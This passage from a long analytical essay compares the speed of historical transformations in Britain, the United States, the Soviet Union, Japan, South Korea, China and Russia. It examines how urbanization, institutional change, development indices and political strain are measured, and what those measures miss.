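| Old definition | 56.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 1.5% a year |
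| New definition | – | 64.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% a year |

In the 1950s, the United States urbanized almost twice as fast under the new definition as under the old one, because so much building took place in suburbs that the old definition left out. Joining the old figure for 1940 to the new one for 1950 gives a rise of 7.5 points in a decade, compared with 3.1 points under the old definition alone. The American row in the table of episodes includes this change of definition. If the two definitions still differed in 1970 by as much as in 1960, the change accounts for about 7 of the 45 points gained since 1880.

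The harmonized method can't yet replace the older series for historical comparisons. Satellite coverage before 1975 is too sparse, so the United Nations estimated the figures for 1950 to 1975 by projecting backwards, often using the national definitions that the method is meant to improve on. The grid can also merge separate towns into one city where a country supplies population counts only for large districts.

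The new data also weaken a common reason for treating urbanization as a sign of economic development. Richer countries tend to be more urban by national definitions. When the United Nations compared income with the share of people living in cities under the harmonized method, the association was far less evident. Some of the link between cities and income may therefore come from how governments define "urban".

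## How quickly institutions are remade

Between 1989 and 1999, Russians saw the end of the one-party state, the planned economy and the Soviet Union. Figures on occupations or cities would show almost no change for a Russian who kept the same job in the same town throughout. People who judge a transformation by its institutions regard institutional change as the deepest kind, because rules determine who may own a factory, who can dismiss a government and what happens when a debtor refuses to pay, and because rules outlast the people who make them. The sociologist William Ogburn and the political scientist Samuel Huntington both worried about institutions falling behind other changes, which assumes that institutions change at their own speed.

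The speed at which institutions are remade is the hardest to measure. A court system, for example, has no natural unit that can be counted the way a census counts farmers. Whoever measures the change has to decide which changes matter and how much each one counts, and much of the measured speed depends on those decisions.

### Williamson's four levels

The economist Oliver Williamson thought that different institutions change on very different time scales, and he sorted them into four levels in *The New Institutional Economics* (2000).

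| Level | What it includes | Time over which it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Traditions, norms, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries |
| Governance | How firms organize their dealings and settle disputes | One to ten years |
| Prices and output | What firms charge and how much they make | Continuously |

Each level constrains the one below it. A contract has to work within the law, and officials struggle to enforce a law that most people think wrong. The top two levels match the economic historian Douglass North's distinction between informal constraints, such as taboos and codes of conduct, and formal rules. Nobody has the power to repeal a custom the way a parliament can repeal a law in an afternoon. Williamson suspected that most customs arose without design. They last because they are useful, because people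 attach symbolic value to them, or because other institutions have come to depend on them.

The time scales are rough orders of magnitude, and Williamson offered no data to support them. He also allowed for exceptions at the level of formal rules, where wars, occupations, foreign threats and collapses occasionally give reformers a brief chance to replace many rules at once. His examples include the occupations after the Second World War and the breakdown of the Soviet Union, so Japan's episode begins just as one such period was ending, and Russia's contains another. He thought countries often waste these chances, partly because nobody understands institutions well enough to know what to do.

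### Scoring political systems

The Polity project, which the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr began in the 1970s, measures political change with a single score. In *Polity IV Project*, Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers (2013) explain how coders rate each country for every year since 1800, or since its independence. They rate how the country chooses its leader, how far other bodies can restrain that leader, and how openly people compete for power. The ratings combine into a score from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. The project counts a move of at least three points within three years as a regime change. A country that gained one point every two years could therefore go from full autocracy to full democracy in 40 years without being counted as having a regime change.

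The historical scores also make slow change look sudden. Because records of small changes are poor, coders usually gave a country the same score from one major change to the next. They began recording smaller changes with the updates of the 1990s, which is partly why recent decades show more change than the nineteenth century.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts on each country to answer detailed questions about each year. A statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for experts who are unusually strict or lenient. V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike Polity, accounts for how many adults may vote.

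To find periods of change in this index, Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, use these rules for democratization:

- An episode starts when the index rises by at least 0.01 in a year.
- It counts only if the total rise reaches 0.10.
- It ends with the last yearly rise of 0.01 or more before the index drops by 0.03 in one year, drops by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another such rise.

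Suppose a country's index starts at 0.30, goes to 0.33, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.42 over the next four years, and then stays flat. The country has had a four-year episode with a total gain of 0.12, or 0.03 a year. If the last figure had been 0.39, it would have had no episode. The same rules apply in reverse to moves toward autocracy.

These rules capture gradual reform better than Polity's three-year limit does, but they still miss change below a minimum speed. A country whose index rose by 0.009 every year for half a century would gain 0.45 without starting an episode. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2024) identified 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019. Only about 32 percent of them led to a change between autocracy and democracy, according to Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026), so counting only regime changes would miss most episodes.

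Collapse causes a different problem. Polity gives special codes to years in which central authority has broken down, but the version made for researchers who need an unbroken series converts those years to 0. If a dictatorship at −7 falls into anarchy, its score rises by seven points, more than twice the change needed to count as a regime change. Our World in Data leaves such years blank, which removes the false improvement but also omits the years when institutions may have changed most. Scores can also miss real change. When the Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia in 1975, they emptied the cities and abolished money, but one unrestrained government had replaced another, so the scores could not reflect the revolution and it had to be recorded separately in Polity.

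Coders also judge with hindsight. Polity treats its scores as tentative for up to five years after a major change, then revises them once the new regime's character is clearer. This probably makes the scores describe a regime more accurately, but a coder who knows that a reform failed may rate its early years lower than people did at the time. Scores assigned promptly, however, may need to be revised. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, lowered the American score by eight points, to 0, as of January 20, 2025, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity. Under Polity's five-year rule, that score is still open to revision.

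From 1880 to 1970, by contrast, the American Polity score stayed at or near +10, even though women gained the vote nationally and most Black Southerners gained it in practice. The score didn't reflect either change because Polity's ratings don't depend on how many people may vote, and the country was already at the top of the scale. V-Dem's index does include the franchise, but it also has a maximum, so a country that already scores above 0.90 can't make the 0.10 rise that counts as an episode.

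### Constitutions, market reforms and state capacity

Dating constitutions requires less judgment. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) uses a historical dataset covering many countries and finds that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, the term after which Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should expire. If the risk were the same every year, about 3.6 percent of constitutions would fall annually. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) finds that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions, which supports Williamson's view of when formal rules change quickly.

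The typical lifespan of a constitution varies widely by region. *Well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts and Sciences, 2007) reports estimates of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, calculated a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in western Europe and North America.

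Jones counted replacements but not amendments, which can matter just as much. The United States has kept its constitution since 1789, but between 1880 and 1970 it added ten amendments, including those that allowed a federal income tax and gave women the vote. A new constitution can also change very little. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, but within a year the state was executing people by the hundreds of thousands.

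The most detailed scores for economic rules come from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which was founded to help post-communist countries build market economies. Its staff rated each country every year on privatization, price controls, banking and other areas of reform. The EBRD's *Transition indicators methodology 1989-2014* describes a scale from 1, for little or no reform, to 4+, for the standards of advanced economies. For the privatization of large firms, a 3 meant that more than 25 percent of their assets were privately owned or being privatized. A 4 required more than 50 percent and significant progress in corporate governance, or how owners supervise managers.

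Stuckler, King and Patton (2009), in *The Social Construction of Successful Market Reforms*, checked the scores against figures that came mostly from the bank's own reports. By 1994 Russia had privatized roughly three-quarters of its large state firms' assets and Poland less than 15 percent, but both scored 3. Across the region, countries whose economies had just grown tended to score higher than their reforms justified. Stuckler and colleagues concluded that the bank had built economic success into its measure of reform. When they used the percentages privatized instead of the scores, the apparent link between large-scale privatization and growth disappeared.

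Russia's score is easier to defend than Stuckler and colleagues admit, because the bank could reasonably have withheld a 4 over poor corporate governance, which a percentage of assets doesn't capture. Poland's score is harder to explain, unless the bank counted many firms that the state was still selling. A more serious problem for measuring speed is their finding that the percentage privatized accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the scores for large firms, but only 13 percent of the variation in their year-to-year changes. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how much a country had privatized but a poor measure of how quickly it was doing so.

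The EBRD dropped most of its country-level scores in its *Transition Report 2015-16* (2015) because progress had gone beyond what they could measure.

Other researchers measure what a state can do rather than what rules it has. A government needs records, trained officials and a fair amount of public cooperation to collect taxes or run schools for everyone. In the United States, about 9 percent of young people finished high school in 1910 and about half did in 1940, according to Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). South Korea enrolled about a third of teenagers in secondary school in the mid-1960s and nearly all of them by the mid-1990s.

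Tax figures are harder to interpret. Chinese government revenue fell from about 31 percent of national output in 1978 to about 11 percent in 1995, then recovered to more than 20 percent by 2012. The state lost some of its ability to raise money, but the fall also reflects the dismantling of the planned economy, since much of the early revenue was profits that state firms handed over under central planning. Revenue figures alone don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

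### British voting rights and Russian reform

Parliament extended the right to vote in Britain through five main acts over almost a century.

| Date of act | Share of adults who could vote afterward |
|---|---|
| Before 1832 | about 5% |
| 1832 | 7% |
| 1867 | 16% |
| 1884 | 28% |
| 1918 | 74% |
| 1928 | 97% |

The average gain was a little under 10 percentage points a decade, but about half of the total came with the act of 1918, at the end of a world war. Only the act of 1832 falls within Britain's comparison episode, and it gave the vote to about 2 percent of adults. That figure understates the reform somewhat, because the act also took seats from nearly empty boroughs and gave them to industrial towns such as Manchester.

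Each act added voters to a system whose elections, courts and parliament already worked, so practice followed the law closely. The people who gained the vote in 1867 used it in the 1868 general election. But until the secret ballot of 1872, a landlord could see how his tenants voted, and residence rules kept about 40 percent of men off the register as late as 1914.

Russia changed its formal rules much faster. The government freed most prices on January 2, 1992, and in October began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state firms. Voters approved a new constitution in December 1993, and the first part of a new civil code took effect in 1995. Measured by laws passed, the change took about three years, whereas Williamson would expect it to take decades.

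Looking back over the 1990s, the EBRD's *Transition report 1999* (1999) concluded that countries could free markets and privatize firms quickly, but that the institutions and behavior a market economy needs took much longer. *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), by Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, was harsher. Black and Kraakman, both American law professors, had helped draft Russia's 1995 company law, which they designed to work even with weak courts. The paper describes how managers and controlling shareholders stripped companies of their assets anyway.

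But firms did use the new courts. Kathryn Hendley, Peter Murrell and Randi Ryterman surveyed 328 Russian industrial firms in 1997 for *Law, Relationships and Private Enforcement* (2000). They found that firms regularly took unpaid debts to court and seldom turned to private enforcers. Russian courts seem to have handled routine debts between firms tolerably well but failed in disputes over who owned a valuable company. Practice therefore changed at different speeds in different parts of the legal system, so no single date marks when the new rules took effect.

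The delay can be far longer in a stable country. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred American states from denying the vote because of race, but southern states evaded it with poll taxes and literacy tests. In 1964 only about 7 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967, two years after the Voting Rights Act, about 60 percent were. Dating this change by the amendment puts it ten years before the American episode begins, while dating it by voter registration puts it almost a century later, near the end of the episode.

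### The seven episodes on a common scale

Polity comes closest to a common scale, because it covers every episode except the first forty years of Britain's. Some scores differ by about a point between editions of the dataset, so the scores below are approximate. The last column counts new constitutions adopted during each episode, including South Korea's wholesale revisions.

| Episode | Polity score | New constitutions |
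|---|---|---|
| Britain | −2 in 1800 to +3 in 1860 | no single document |
| United States | at or near +10 throughout | none |
| Soviet Union | between −7 and −9 throughout | 1936 |
| Japan | +10 from 1952 | none |
| South Korea | +3 to +6, with a low of −9 in 1972 | 1972, 1980, 1987 |
| China | −7 throughout | 1982 |
| Russia | −4 to +3 | 1993 |

The scores are informative for South Korea and Russia, and to a lesser extent for Britain. Even for South Korea, the net change of three points does not show the fall into dictatorship and the return to elections in 1987. The United States and Japan were at the top of the scale. Japan's major political changes, including votes for women and the constitution of 1947, came under the American occupation, just before the country's episode starts.

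The scores for the Soviet Union and China leave out the most. Marshall and colleagues excluded state control of the economy because they regard it as a policy choice, not a defining feature of autocracy, so neither Stalin's seizure of peasant land nor China's turn to markets changes the score. The other measures don't capture these changes either. V-Dem's episodes start in 1900, which excludes Britain, and they too concern elections, while the EBRD scores cover only Russia among the seven.

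A simpler measure, which needs no expert scores, is the share of people or property that a new rule covers.

| Change | Share covered | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults with the vote | 5% to 97% | 1832–1928 | 1 |
| Soviet peasant households in collective farms | 2% to 93% | 1928–1937 | 10 |
| Chinese farm teams that returned land to households | 1% to 98% | 1979–1983 | 24 |
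| Assets of large Russian state firms in private hands | almost 0% to about 75% | 1991–1994 | 25 |

The Chinese figures come from Justin Yifu Lin's *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), and the Soviet ones from official statistics. They show very fast change in two countries whose Polity scores hardly moved. But the rows are not strictly comparable, because a vote, a farm and a share in a steelworks matter to people in different ways. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a new rule worked. Russian managers often kept control of privatized firms. In China, some villages had secretly divided their land before the government allowed it, so the new rule there legalized an existing practice.

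## Whether the measures rank the episodes alike

Kuznets expected income, work and institutions to change together. The table ranks the comparison episodes on each measure, with 1 as the fastest. The income column uses growth per head, the farm column uses percentage points lost per decade, and the urban column uses the gap between urban and rural growth rates. The last column uses how many points a year a major new rule's coverage of people or property grew. Japan, South Korea and the United States have no comparable figure for this last measure.

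| Episode | Income | Farm employment | Urban share | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 3 | 4 | gap |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 | 2 | gap |
| China | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 5 | 5 | 5 | gap |
| Britain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Russia | 7 (fell) | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The first three columns put the bottom three episodes in the same order but the top four in largely different orders. The correlation between the income and farm rankings is 0.75 across all seven episodes, where 1 would mean an identical order, and −0.4 among the four fastest. Four cases are too few to make that last figure reliable, but they give no sign that the country with the fastest income growth also moved its people fastest.

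### Where the rankings disagree

The Soviet Union ranks first for movement out of farming and into towns but only fourth for income. The difference is partly due to the choice of prices, since valuing output at 1928 prices would put the country first for income too. Some of the difference that remains at later prices is probably real. In a market economy, people mostly leave farms because other work pays better, so incomes rise as they move. The Soviet state drove peasants off the land whether or not the farms could spare them. Peasants killed much of their livestock rather than surrender it to the collectives, and the country lost nearly half its cattle between 1928 and 1933. These losses offset some of the gain from new factories.

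Japan ranks first on income but lower on the other two measures. The war had cut its income far more than it had raised farming's share of workers, so starting in 1950 exaggerates Japan's change most on income. Measured from 1940, Japanese income grew only about as fast as the Soviet Union's. In addition, most of the boom came from higher output within each sector, and counting the people who changed sectors doesn't capture that growth.

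Britain ranks sixth on all three measures, but this agreement is misleading. Only 37 percent of British workers farmed in 1759. China reached that share around 2010, when its income per head was more than three times Britain's in the 1760s. Many of the British workers who had left farming by then spun, wove or made nails by hand in villages. Their move out of farming didn't bring them into towns, and it raised income only modestly because the new work produced little more per person than farming did. The move out of farming came first, followed by the growth of towns and then faster income growth. The conventional dates therefore cover the end of the first change, the height of the second and the beginning of the third.

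Russia ranks last on the farm, urban and income measures and first on institutions. Its farm and urban ranks mean little, because the Soviet Union had already completed the moves out of farming and into cities. The gap between its income and institutions ranks is more interesting. A government can change who owns a steelworks by decree, but the steelworks still has to find new suppliers and customers. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer, in *Disorganization* (1997), argued that this difficulty explains much of the collapse in output. Under central planning, a factory often had only one supplier for each critical part. Once the plan no longer compelled deliveries, a supplier could hold out for a better price, and one failed bargain could stop a chain of production. They found that output fell most for the goods with the most complex production.

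China returned land to households about as quickly as Russia privatized, but Chinese income rose, perhaps partly because a household farm depends on few specialized suppliers. Based on these two cases alone, the speed of institutional change seems to be of very little use in predicting whether income will rise or fall.

### Why weights matter

One way to settle such disagreements is to combine the measures into a single index, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a country's income and health scores both rise in each of two 20-year periods.

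| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in income score | 30 | 15 |
| Gain in health score | 10 | 30 |
| Combined gain, equal weights | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Combined gain, income two-thirds | 23.3 | 20.0 |

The second period was faster with equal weights, but the first was faster with two-thirds of the weight on income. The order reverses when the weight on income passes 57 percent, and nothing in the data shows whether 50 or 60 percent is correct.

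If one episode was faster than another on every component, it ranks higher however the components are weighted. The seven episodes make 21 pairs, and in 16 of them one episode was faster on income, farming and urban share, as South Korea was compared with China. The order of the other five pairs depends on the weights. These are Japan against South Korea, China and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union against South Korea and China. If institutions are added as a fourth component, Russia's comparisons with Britain, China and the Soviet Union also depend on the weights.

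### Morris's index of social development

In *Social Development* (2010), the Stanford historian Ian Morris built an index covering 16,000 years to ask why the West came to dominate the world. He defines social development as a society's capacity to get things done, and scores it on four traits: energy capture (the food, fuel and raw materials used per person), organization (the population of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The region that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other score is proportional. Americans used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, which scores 250 points. Morris estimates that people in the leading Western economies used 38,000 in 1800, which scores about 41.

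| Western score | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 | Multiplied by, 19th century | Multiplied by, 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 41.4 | 100.3 | 250.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Organization | 8.4 | 61.8 | 156.4 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| War-making | 0.5 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 10 | 50 |
| Information technology | 0.3 | 3.2 | 250.0 | 11 | 78 |
| Total | 50.6 | 170.2 | 906.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The total rose clearly faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. But energy use grew almost equally in the two centuries and the largest city grew far more in the nineteenth, so the result depends on weapons and computers. Without those two traits, the total grew 3.3-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.5-fold in the twentieth. Cutting the maximum for each trait from 250 points to about 66 is enough to make the two centuries equally fast.

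Morris weights the traits equally, following the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who saw no obvious reason to favor one over another. Morris adds that even if there were a reason, the same weights would hardly hold for 16 millennia. That is fair, but giving the traits equal maximum scores doesn't give them equal influence. Energy made up 82 percent of the Western score in 1800 and 28 percent in 2000, so the index mostly measures energy for nearly all of history.

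This matters less for Morris's question, which was when East or West led. He found that energy alone gives much the same answer, and that the answer holds if every Western score is 10 percent too low and every Eastern one 10 percent too high, or the reverse. Errors of 20 percent would overturn it. The index can't rank the comparison episodes in any case, because it covers only the most developed part of each region and has one reading per century, so Japan's whole postwar boom falls between two readings.

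### An index of human development since 1870

Prados de la Escosura (2021), in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, set out to measure what people are able to do and be. The index extends the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, by adding political freedom. It has four components:

- life expectancy at birth, on a scale from 20 to 85 years
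- average years of schooling among people aged 15 and over, from 0 to 15
- income per head, from $100 to $47,000 in 1990 prices
- V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds civil liberties and limits on government to its measure of elections, from 0 to 1

Democracy goes in as it stands. Income enters as a logarithm, so each doubling adds about 0.11 to the score whether the country is rich or poor. Health and education use a formula that rewards gains near the top of the scale. If *x* is the actual value, *m* the minimum and *M* the maximum, then

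score = [ln(*M* − *m*) − ln(*M* − *x*)] / ln(*M* − *m*)

A rise in life expectancy from 30 to 40 adds 0.05, and a rise from 70 to 80 adds 0.26. Prados de la Escosura justifies this with evidence that longer lives are also healthier at each age and that longer schooling tends to be better schooling, though the evidence on health goes back only to 1990. The index is the fourth root of the product of the four scores:

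index = (health × education × income × democracy)^(1/4)

Because the index multiplies its components, a country can't easily make up for a very low score on one with a high score on another. The index has separate figures for several of the comparison countries at dates close to the episodes.

| Country and years | Index, start and end | Growth of index per year | Income growth per year in the nearest episode |
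|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1985–1995 | 0.228 to 0.377 | 5.2% | −2.9% |
| Japan, 1950–1975 | 0.304 to 0.575 | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| China, 1975–2015 | 0.125 to 0.250 | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Russia, 1929–1938 | 0.089 to 0.102 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

On the index, Russia in its worst peacetime decade since the 1930s improved twice as fast as Japan during its boom. For the index to rise that much, the product of the four scores had to rise about 7.5-fold. Income and life expectancy were both falling, so nearly all of the increase must have come from democracy, which started close to zero. Because the index is the fourth root of that product, doubling the democracy score lifts the index by 19 percent, whether the score goes from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.40 to 0.80. Someone who cares about political freedom may accept the result, but it is a poor guide to how quickly Russian life changed overall because it depends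 so heavily on how close to zero the experts placed the late Soviet Union.

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking even when the components keep equal weights. In Prados de la Escosura's version, the world index grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1913 to 1950 and 1.3 percent from 1950 to 1985. An alternative that divides each component by its maximum gives 1.1 percent for the earlier period and 1.4 percent for the later one.

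Critics of the United Nations index have made similar complaints. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated that its 2010 formula implies that longer life is worth 17,000 times as much, relative to income, in the richest countries as in the poorest. Prados de la Escosura replies that this only reflects how little extra income adds to the choices of people who are already rich. He also cites a statistical test that derives weights from how the components vary and finds that equal weights are about right. But such a test only describes how health, schooling and income vary together, so it can't show how much a year of life matters compared with a year of school.

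### Levels that agree and speeds that don't

Over long periods the measures move together. Philipp Koch, Viktor Stojkoski and César Hidalgo provide some of the broadest evidence in *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*. They took about 563,000 biographies of notable people in Europe and North America and counted how many painters, lawyers, inventors and others were born or died in each place. They trained a model to predict known incomes from these counts, at 50-year intervals from 1300 to 2000. In tests on countries left out of the training, the model explained 90 percent of the variation in income, compared with 86 percent for a baseline that used only a place's wider region and earlier income.

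The resulting estimates correlate with urbanization between 1500 and 1950, body height in the eighteenth century, a measure of well-being in 1850 and the volume of churches built from 1300 to 1450. The correlation with urbanization is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians used town populations to construct some of the income figures behind the model. They didn't use height data for those figures, so the correlation with height isn't weakened in the same way.

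The measures may still disagree about speed over a decade or two. For example, a country's income might double in one period and its urban population in the next.

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Urban population | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Both series rise eightfold in 120 years, and their levels, measured in doublings, have a correlation of 0.88. Yet in every 20-year period one series doubles while the other does not change, so the correlation between their changes is −1. The levels are highly correlated mainly because both series trend upward. Comparing changes over short periods removes most of that trend and leaves the differences in timing.

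Without its income component, Prados de la Escosura's index of world human development grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1870 to 2015, close to the 1.6 percent for income per head. But from 1914 to 1950 income growth slowed while human development made large gains, and from 1950 to 1973 income grew faster than human development. *Augmented Human Development in the Age of Globalisation* (2021), his short account of the research, attributes much of the early gain to the germ theory of disease. Methods of preventing infection were cheap enough to spread to countries whose incomes were barely growing.

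Koch and his colleagues also tried to predict growth rates instead of income levels, but the biographies did not significantly improve on the baseline. The researchers suggest that a shortage of data could be the cause, since each growth rate requires two observations and they had only 455 growth rates, compared with more than 1,300 income levels. Even with more data, growth would be harder to predict, because income differences between places build up over centuries, while an error in either of two income estimates can be larger than the change between them.

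## Whether faster change puts more strain on people

Many writers on industrialization have held that a society can absorb almost any change that comes slowly enough, but that the same change does damage when it comes too fast. Strain here means harm or disorder that accompanies change, and it can show up in wages, heights, death rates and political violence. Japan and South Korea industrialized much faster than Britain but did not suffer far more than Britain did during the industrial revolution, which suggests that speed alone does not cause strain. The best-known defenders of the view that fast change does damage were, however, making a subtler claim than that speed alone is the cause.

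### The gap between change and adaptation

The sociologist William Ogburn named the idea "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He separated material things, such as factories and machines, from the "adaptive culture" of laws and customs that people use to manage them. Machines usually change first, and for a while the old rules stay in force even though they fit the new machines badly.

Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. Under American common law an injured worker had to sue his employer, and he could lose if he had accepted the risks of the job or been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. These rules did little harm when tools were simple, but by 1913 accidents at work were killing about 25,000 Americans a year. Germany had introduced automatic compensation in 1884. Only five American states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, but 42 did by 1921.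 Ogburn thought such delays had ordinary causes. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the new laws had to persuade many people who didn't need them.

Measuring a lag requires knowing when people first needed a new rule and when it was adopted. Statute books record when it was adopted, but when people first needed it is a matter of opinion. Ogburn thought conservation of American forests should have begun around 1875 and did not really start before 1904, though he admitted that both dates were hard to fix. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received the idea of lag, notes that critics attacked it as subjective. It argues that the idea stayed popular for so long because it let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure.

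In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) argued that when English landlords enclosed open fields and common land, often for sheep, whether the people they displaced found other work in time depended on "the relative rates of change and adjustment". Tudor and early Stuart governments repeatedly passed laws against enclosure, and landlords evaded them, sometimes by plowing a single furrow across a pasture. In his view, the laws still slowed enclosure enough to make it bearable, though later historians called them futile because they failed to stop it. He believed that the industrial revolution caused far worse dislocation.

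Polanyi did not estimate how much the laws had slowed enclosure. J. R. Wordie, in *The Chronology of English Enclosure, 1500–1914* (1983), later estimated that landlords enclosed only about 2 percent of England in the sixteenth century and 24 percent in the seventeenth. The low sixteenth-century figure could mean that the Crown was holding landlords back, as Polanyi argued, but it could equally mean that they had little to gain from enclosing until later.

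Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, disputed the common belief that growth makes countries stable. He argued that rapid growth pulls people away from family, class and village, whether they are getting richer or poorer, and that the newly rich want power and status to match their money. He also expected many of the poor to become poorer in absolute terms, partly because average income can rise while most people's incomes fall. If five households each earn 10 and later earn 8, 8, 9, 12 and 23, average income rises by 20 percent while the middle household's income falls by 10 percent.

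Another of Olson's reasons was that fast growth requires heavy investment, which leaves less to consume. Consumption does fall, but it may recover quickly. If a country cuts consumption from 95 to 80 percent of its output to invest more, output must grow by about 19 percent before people consume as much as before. That takes three years at 6 percent growth but nearly nine at 2 percent, so consumption recovers most slowly where the investment yields little.

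Olson's cases included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) calls his general argument at least half right but some of his evidence silly. For example, he used controlled elections in communist Czechoslovakia to show that prosperity had made voters more radical. Olson himself thought it absurd to explain instability by growth alone.

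Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, blamed political disorder on schooling, newspapers and city life, which he called social mobilization. He argued that these raise people's wants faster than a poor economy can meet them, and that the frustration turns into disorder if people have little chance to move up and if parties and other political institutions can't absorb them. In South Korea around 1960, by one estimate he cites, law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could employ. Students led the revolt that brought down the government in 1960. He also thought modernization had sped up. He used a scheme from the historian Cyril Black, in which modernizing leaders took 183 years to consolidate their hold in England, 89 in the United States and an average of 29 in countries that began in the early twentieth century.

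Ogburn, Polanyi and Huntington all allow for rapid change without harm, provided that adaptation is rapid too. This makes their view more plausible than a claim about speed alone, but also harder to test, because anyone can explain the presence or absence of harm afterward by how quickly society must have adapted. Testing the view requires measuring adaptation separately from harm, for example by looking at sewers built, benefits paid or votes granted.

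### Growth as a way of easing conflict

Other writers hold that economic growth eases conflict and that contraction causes harm. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people judge their lives against both their own past and the lives of others. When most incomes are rising, people can feel successful without getting ahead of their neighbors, and they become more tolerant and more willing to share power. When incomes stagnate, one group can gain only if another loses.

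Albert Hirschman, in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (1973), described how growth might at first please the people it leaves behind and later anger them. He imagined two lanes of traffic stuck in a tunnel. When one lane starts to move, drivers in the other are pleased at first, because they expect to move soon. If they stay stuck, they become angrier than before. On this account, growth gives a government time only while the people left behind expect their turn to come.

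James Davies argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that revolutions happen when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal. That would explain Olson's Russian case at least as well as growth does. The Russian economy grew quickly before 1914, but the revolution came in the third year of a war that had disrupted the food supply.

### Growth and political violence

Huntington relied on early statistical comparisons. Across 67 countries, the speed of change in schooling, literacy, urbanization and other indicators between 1935 and 1962 had a correlation of 0.65 with political instability between 1955 and 1961. Poverty probably explains some of this correlation. Huntington observed that such indicators, apart from income growth, tend to change fastest in the least developed countries, and those countries were less stable anyway. The researchers also measured change up to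 1962, after the instability it was supposed to explain.

His literacy figures are better evidence against the claim that poverty explains everything. Instability was most common in countries where between 25 and 60 percent of people could read, affecting 22 of 23, compared with 5 of the 23 countries with literacy above 90 percent and 3 of the 6 with literacy below 10 percent. Six countries are too few to establish that the least literate societies were more stable than those in the middle.

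Income growth showed a different pattern. Huntington reprinted a table of 53 countries that compares growth in income per head, mostly during the 1950s, with deaths from domestic political violence between 1950 and 1962.

| Growth of income per head per year | Countries | Countries with at least 10 deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or more | 7 | 0 |
| 4% to 5.9% | 9 | 3 |
| 2% to 3.9% | 17 | 4 |
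| 1% to 1.9% | 14 | 7 |
| Below 1% | 6 | 5 |

There was far more violence at the bottom of this table than at the top, the opposite of what Olson's argument predicts. Huntington pointed out that rich countries were both calmer and faster-growing at the time, which accounts for part of the pattern. Among 34 poorer countries, the correlation between growth and deaths was −0.07, which is close to zero. He concluded that social mobilization was much more destabilizing than economic development.

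Longer records also cast doubt on the social mobilization explanation. In *The Rebellious Century* (1975), Charles, Louise and Richard Tilly studied violent clashes in France, Italy and Germany from 1830 to 1930. They found that violence did not generally follow rapid urban growth. Violence followed struggles over political power more closely, and newcomers to a city were often too poorly organized to take part.

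Comparing growth with violence can't show which causes the other, because fighting also damages economies. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti therefore used rainfall, which war can't change. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, a period when most people there depended on farms without irrigation. They estimated how much changes in rainfall altered economic growth, then tested whether the growth predicted by rainfall was related to civil conflict, meaning fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year. A loss of 5 percentage points of growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, or about half.

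In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict: A Comment* (2011), Antonio Ciccone objected that rainfall tends to return to its average, so a large drop often follows an unusually wet year and need not mean a drought. When he used the amount of rain instead of its change, the link with conflict was not robust. Miguel and Satyanath replied that their result held for the original years, but agreed that it weakened after 2000. The method also assumes that rain affects fighting only through income, but flooded roads can also stop an army.

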